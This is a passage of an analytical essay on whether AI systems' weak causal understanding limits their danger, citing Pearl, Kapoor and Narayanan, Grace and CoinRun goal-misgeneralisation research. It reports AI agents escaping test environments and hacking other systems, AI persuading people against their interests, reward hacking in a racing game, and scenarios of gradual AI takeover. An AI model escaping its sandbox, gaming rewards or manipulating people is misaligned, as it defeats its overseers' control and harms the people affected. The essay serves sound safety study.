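In the 2023 interview with Mackenzie, Pearl described himself as torn about the danger. "Maybe it's a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid," he said, and added that "maybe we are safe" from the creation of a new species. He based this both on ChatGPT's limited abilities and on his view that language models had slowed progress towards general AI by drawing resources away from what he considered the correct approach.

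He thought ChatGPT called for some regulation because dictators or greedy businesses could already use it to distort information and control part of a population. General AI worried him far more. He used to compare it to raising teenagers, who think faster than their parents but usually turn out well. He gave up the comparison because the machines would be vastly faster and know vastly more, and he did not know how to begin to control them. He thought such a machine might try out the idea of dominating the world, enjoy it and continue.

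Pearl also said that the sign of the change would be a machine that could choose its next experiment, revise its theory and continue to make progress. He expected general AI to surpass scientists in this way, but said no machine could yet revise its theory like this. By late 2026, agents such as GPT-6 Astra could do much of this, though not reliably. Work on language models has led to machines that experiment, contrary to the assumption behind Pearl's reassurance.

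### When people supply the plan

How much protection a model's lack of causal knowledge gives depends on how much of that knowledge the task requires from the model. Many kinds of misuse require very little, because a person supplies the plan. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a fraudster who uses a model to write a convincing email. The model can't distinguish fraud from marketing here, because the difference lies in what the sender does with the email. The fraudster understands how the email will lead to the theft, and the model only has to write it well. The model's lack of information about the plan gives no protection in this case and may even make the fraud easier, since a model with that information could refuse to help.

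Better causal understanding matters more when the user has a harmful aim but no idea how to achieve it. Even without that understanding, a model may have read the relevant facts, and reciting them can give the user enough to act on. Physical projects also face obstacles such as the need for materials and practical skill. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defences at the stages where people obtain and screen materials, whether or not an attacker has used AI.

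They don't claim that weak models make misuse unlikely. In a May 2026 post, they separate their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. They expect AI to affect employment slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, but attackers don't have to wait for that. How much harm misuse causes depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability, so they want governments to invest in defences throughout society. Critics who rely on models' weak causal reasoning would need a separate argument about misuse.

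Some accidents require no planning. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could misbehave and cause a catastrophic loss of data. The damage would depend on how many devices the agent controls, not on how far ahead it can plan, and an agent with a poor grasp of consequences would be more likely to cause such an accident.

### When failed attempts cost little

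*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) points out that where testing is cheap and fast, massive trial and error can take the place of intelligence. A system with only a vague idea of what will work can try many options and keep the one that does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

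P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 4 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 10% | 63% |

Better causal knowledge raises p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and easier attempts raise n, the number of attempts. When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends roughly on p times n, so a system whose poorer understanding of its target makes p ten times smaller can make up for this with ten times as many attempts. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overestimates the chance of success for a system that keeps repeating one mistaken idea. It also leaves out defenders, who may notice the failures and respond.

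Breaking into computers is closer to this case than most kinds of harm are. Programs respond in seconds, usually behave the same way under the same conditions, and often show whether an attempt worked. Similar features helped agents rewrite Bun.

According to a December 2026 Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that year that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These cases show that current agents can act dangerously despite their causal weaknesses, but the incidents aren't evidence that agents can carry out a long plan in politics or business, where feedback is slower and harder to interpret.

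Easy testing also helps defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that automated searches for security flaws tend to favour defence, because defenders can use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If so, widespread AI hacking ability could leave well-maintained systems safer and neglected ones more exposed. Either way, the outcome depends on how quickly people fix the flaws, and an attacker's weak grasp of causes has little effect on that speed.

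Trial and error helps much less where tests are slow and expensive. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that this restricts even a superintelligent system in the physical world. Experiments may require fabrication, safety measures and long periods of observation. Running many at once saves only some of the time, because the choice of one experiment often depends on the results of another. A machine would have to get around this bottleneck to invent a decisive new technology quickly.

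### Steering a government or an economy

The causal limit has most force in politics and economics, where events are slow, seldom repeat and have many causes at once. Suppose that a campaign tactic raises a party's national vote by 2 percentage points, and that for other reasons the vote typically varies by 5 points from one election to the next. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment with a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect needs about

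16 × 5² / 2² = 100

elections with the tactic and another 100 without it. At one election every four years, that would take 800 years. Records of past elections provide more cases, but parties chose their tactics for reasons that also affected the results, and opponents may respond differently next time.

This makes it hard for any planner to learn how to steer a country towards a chosen outcome. Even an agent that had read every history book would have to choose between rival explanations without enough evidence to tell which was right. If it acted on the wrong one, it might not get a second chance. Here the critics have a good case against stories in which a machine works out a long political plan in advance and carries it out without a mistake.

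Success at forecasting doesn't refute these causal limits. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that AI systems now outdo the best human forecasters, based mainly on their profits. One company's system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses results that mostly concern geopolitics, and expects further gains of ordinary size. So the 2025 prediction by Kapoor and Narayanan about forecasting looks wrong, or soon will. But a system that can forecast an election well enough to bet on it may still be unable to identify what would change the result, because the patterns it relies on may not be causes.

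Parts of politics do allow cheap experiments, however. Suppose a message changes the answers of 2 people in 100 to a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided. The variance of a single answer is 0.25, so an experimenter needs about

16 × 0.25 / 0.02² = 10,000

people in each group, and a large website could reach them in a day. An agent may therefore be able to learn how to persuade individuals long before it can learn how to steer a country.

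Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes research in which AI out-persuaded some of the most practised human persuaders. In an earlier experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people paid to persuade quiz takers, whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and this affected how much the quiz takers earned. So a 2024 model could already persuade people to act against their interests, at least when the stakes were small. These results weaken Landgrebe and Smith's assumption that only a general intelligence could win people's cooperation, though winning an argument is much easier than getting help with a long and complicated project.

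The researchers Techdirt quotes worry about who will control such systems. If everyone uses the same few models to make their case, the companies that supply them could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The companies would rely on their own understanding of politics to choose those positions, and the models would only need to persuade.

Causing damage is also easier than bringing about a chosen outcome. An investor who can't predict where a market will settle may still be able to start a panic. And a system seeking power doesn't need to plan every step in advance. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes a sudden takeover from a gradual one, in which AI systems accumulate resources because they are better at it than people. In a gradual takeover, the systems would get frequent feedback, such as monthly profits,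 and could correct mistakes along the way. The difficulty of long-range prediction is a stronger objection to a sudden takeover, if that depends on a plan that must work the first time.

### Harm from acting on a correlation

A system can also do harm because its causal beliefs are wrong. Suppose 5 in 100 people from a certain district would default on a loan at the normal interest rate, but a bank's model predicts that 8 in 100 will. The bank therefore charges these customers more. The higher payments raise the default rate to 8 in 100, so the forecast turns out to be correct, but only because the bank acted on it.

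More records from the same bank would not expose the mistake, because the forecast and the results agree. To find it, the bank would have to offer the normal rate to some of these customers, chosen at random, and compare their results with the rest. The harm grows with the number of banks that trust the model, even though the model has no harmful aim or plan. Kapoor and Narayanan expect market pressure and regulation to correct many unsafe products, as they have with self-driving cars, where a crash quickly damages the company responsible. They concede that this has worked less well for social media, where it is hard to establish what caused a harm. It is also hard to establish the cause when a forecast makes itself come true.

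The loan model is a poor guide to action, but it is also passive. A more worrying case is an agent that understands how to get things done but is wrong about which goal to pursue.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

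This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something that only correlated with its intended goal in training. It had learned by acting, so its data were interventional, but reaching the coin always meant reaching the end of the level, and the reward was the same whichever the agent pursued. Going right was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin.

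In CoinRun, the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted, and the agent still learned something else. A badly chosen reward is a different problem. Brookings describes a racing game whose developers wanted the agent to win but rewarded it for points, so it went in circles collecting them.

Calling this a goal may seem to read too much into a program that runs to the right. Langosco and colleagues therefore gave a formal definition. Let τ be the path that the system takes through the new environment. They compare two explanations of it:

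p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) · η(d)

The first takes the probability that an agent with goal R would follow the path and averages it over possible goals, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand, η(R). The second does the same for mechanical rules d that have no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. The calculation is impractical for large networks, but the researchers did it in a small grid world.

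Grace discusses a similar distinction. A system made of many fixed responses could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to do it, and would not seek power to do so. A system without a causal model may well be of this kind, which gives the critics some support. The CoinRun agent is evidence that learned behaviour can stay competent when aimed at the wrong goal, but not that an agent will invent new ways to reach that goal.

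Agents in other games confused their goals in different ways. In one game, the agent learned to go to a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In another, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it treated them as a goal in themselves, collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

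Later work confirmed the CoinRun result. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the agent missed the coin, it did not go back.

A small amount of varied data can prevent the error. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in about 55% of such levels, it misses the reward in only 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9%, of all training levels. That small loss of reward was enough to teach many agents to seek the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze with cheese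 as the reward, the agent relied on location unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

The remedy requires someone to know which correlation to break. As an alternative, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) explores training a CoinRun agent to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help instead of acting. This depends on the agent noticing that something has changed, and a coin in an unusual place is easier to notice than a subtle change in a business or a government.

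Grace doubts that such errors will be catastrophic. Networks learn what human faces look like with only small mistakes, and they might learn human values just as well, with the remaining errors shrinking as data accumulate. CoinRun suggests caution about relying on more data. The agent's learned goal fitted the intended one perfectly in training but diverged from it completely when the coin was moved. Training on more levels with the coin in its usual place would not have narrowed that gap, but including a few levels with the coin elsewhere did.

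Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues a wrong goal can use all its abilities to reach very bad outcomes. The critics overlook this possibility because they treat causal understanding as a single quantity. An agent can understand well how its actions change the world and still be mistaken about which changes its developers wanted.

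### An alignment problem or a capability problem

In 2022, some AI safety researchers argued that varied data could not cure spurious correlations. They expected causal confusion to harm alignment more than capability. Many people hoped that larger networks would be highly competent, understand human concepts and reason with those concepts. The researchers thought causal confusion was likely to prevent the reasoning, somewhat less likely to prevent the understanding and least likely to prevent the competence. If they are right, a network could become very capable while reasoning with concepts that don't match the ones people use to instruct it.

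A commenter replied that this was mainly a capability problem, at least where the concern is a future superintelligence. All systems make mistakes in new conditions, as people did when they put lead in petrol. A superintelligence might be disastrously wrong about something like human consciousness, but the commenter thought this a minor risk compared with the other reasons it might kill people. The researchers answered that their argument was about systems trained passively at large scale. If these systems stayed confused, they probably wouldn't count as general intelligence, which almost by definition rules out such confusion.

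Another commenter asked for examples in which a hidden variable threatens safety. A model might not know which website a text came from, or how much memory a program's author had available, but mistakes about these seemed likely to make it less useful rather than dangerous.

The two sides seem to have different errors in mind. A mistake about available memory makes a program fail, while an agent that is mistaken about the coin keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. Causal confusion is mainly a capability problem when it concerns means and an alignment problem when it concerns ends. The researchers' ranking is plausible for systems with a lot of practice, because practice corrects mistakes about means whenever they lower the reward. It corrects a mistaken goal only if pursuing it lowers the reward during training.

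The researchers also warned that a model might suddenly lose its causal confusion during later training and become much more competent in many situations. Small experiments make this plausible. A new last layer removed most of the Waterbirds network's errors, de Haan and colleagues corrected their confused networks with tens of attempts, and three weaker models ran controlled experiments when given a written procedure. In each case, the system already had much of the required ability, and a small change allowed it to use that ability.

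There is less evidence of a sudden jump across many tasks at once. The length of tasks that agents can complete has grown very fast, but METR's measurements fit a steady doubling better than a single jump. Even so, a developer who judged a model safe because it was weak at causal reasoning would need to retest it after further training or changes to its instructions or software.

Removing the confusion might not make such a model safer, either. If the CoinRun agent understood enemies and obstacles perfectly, it would reach the end of the level more often and still ignore the coin. Even knowing what the developers want may not correct an agent's behaviour, as when Claude went back to giving discounts in Anthropic's office shop.
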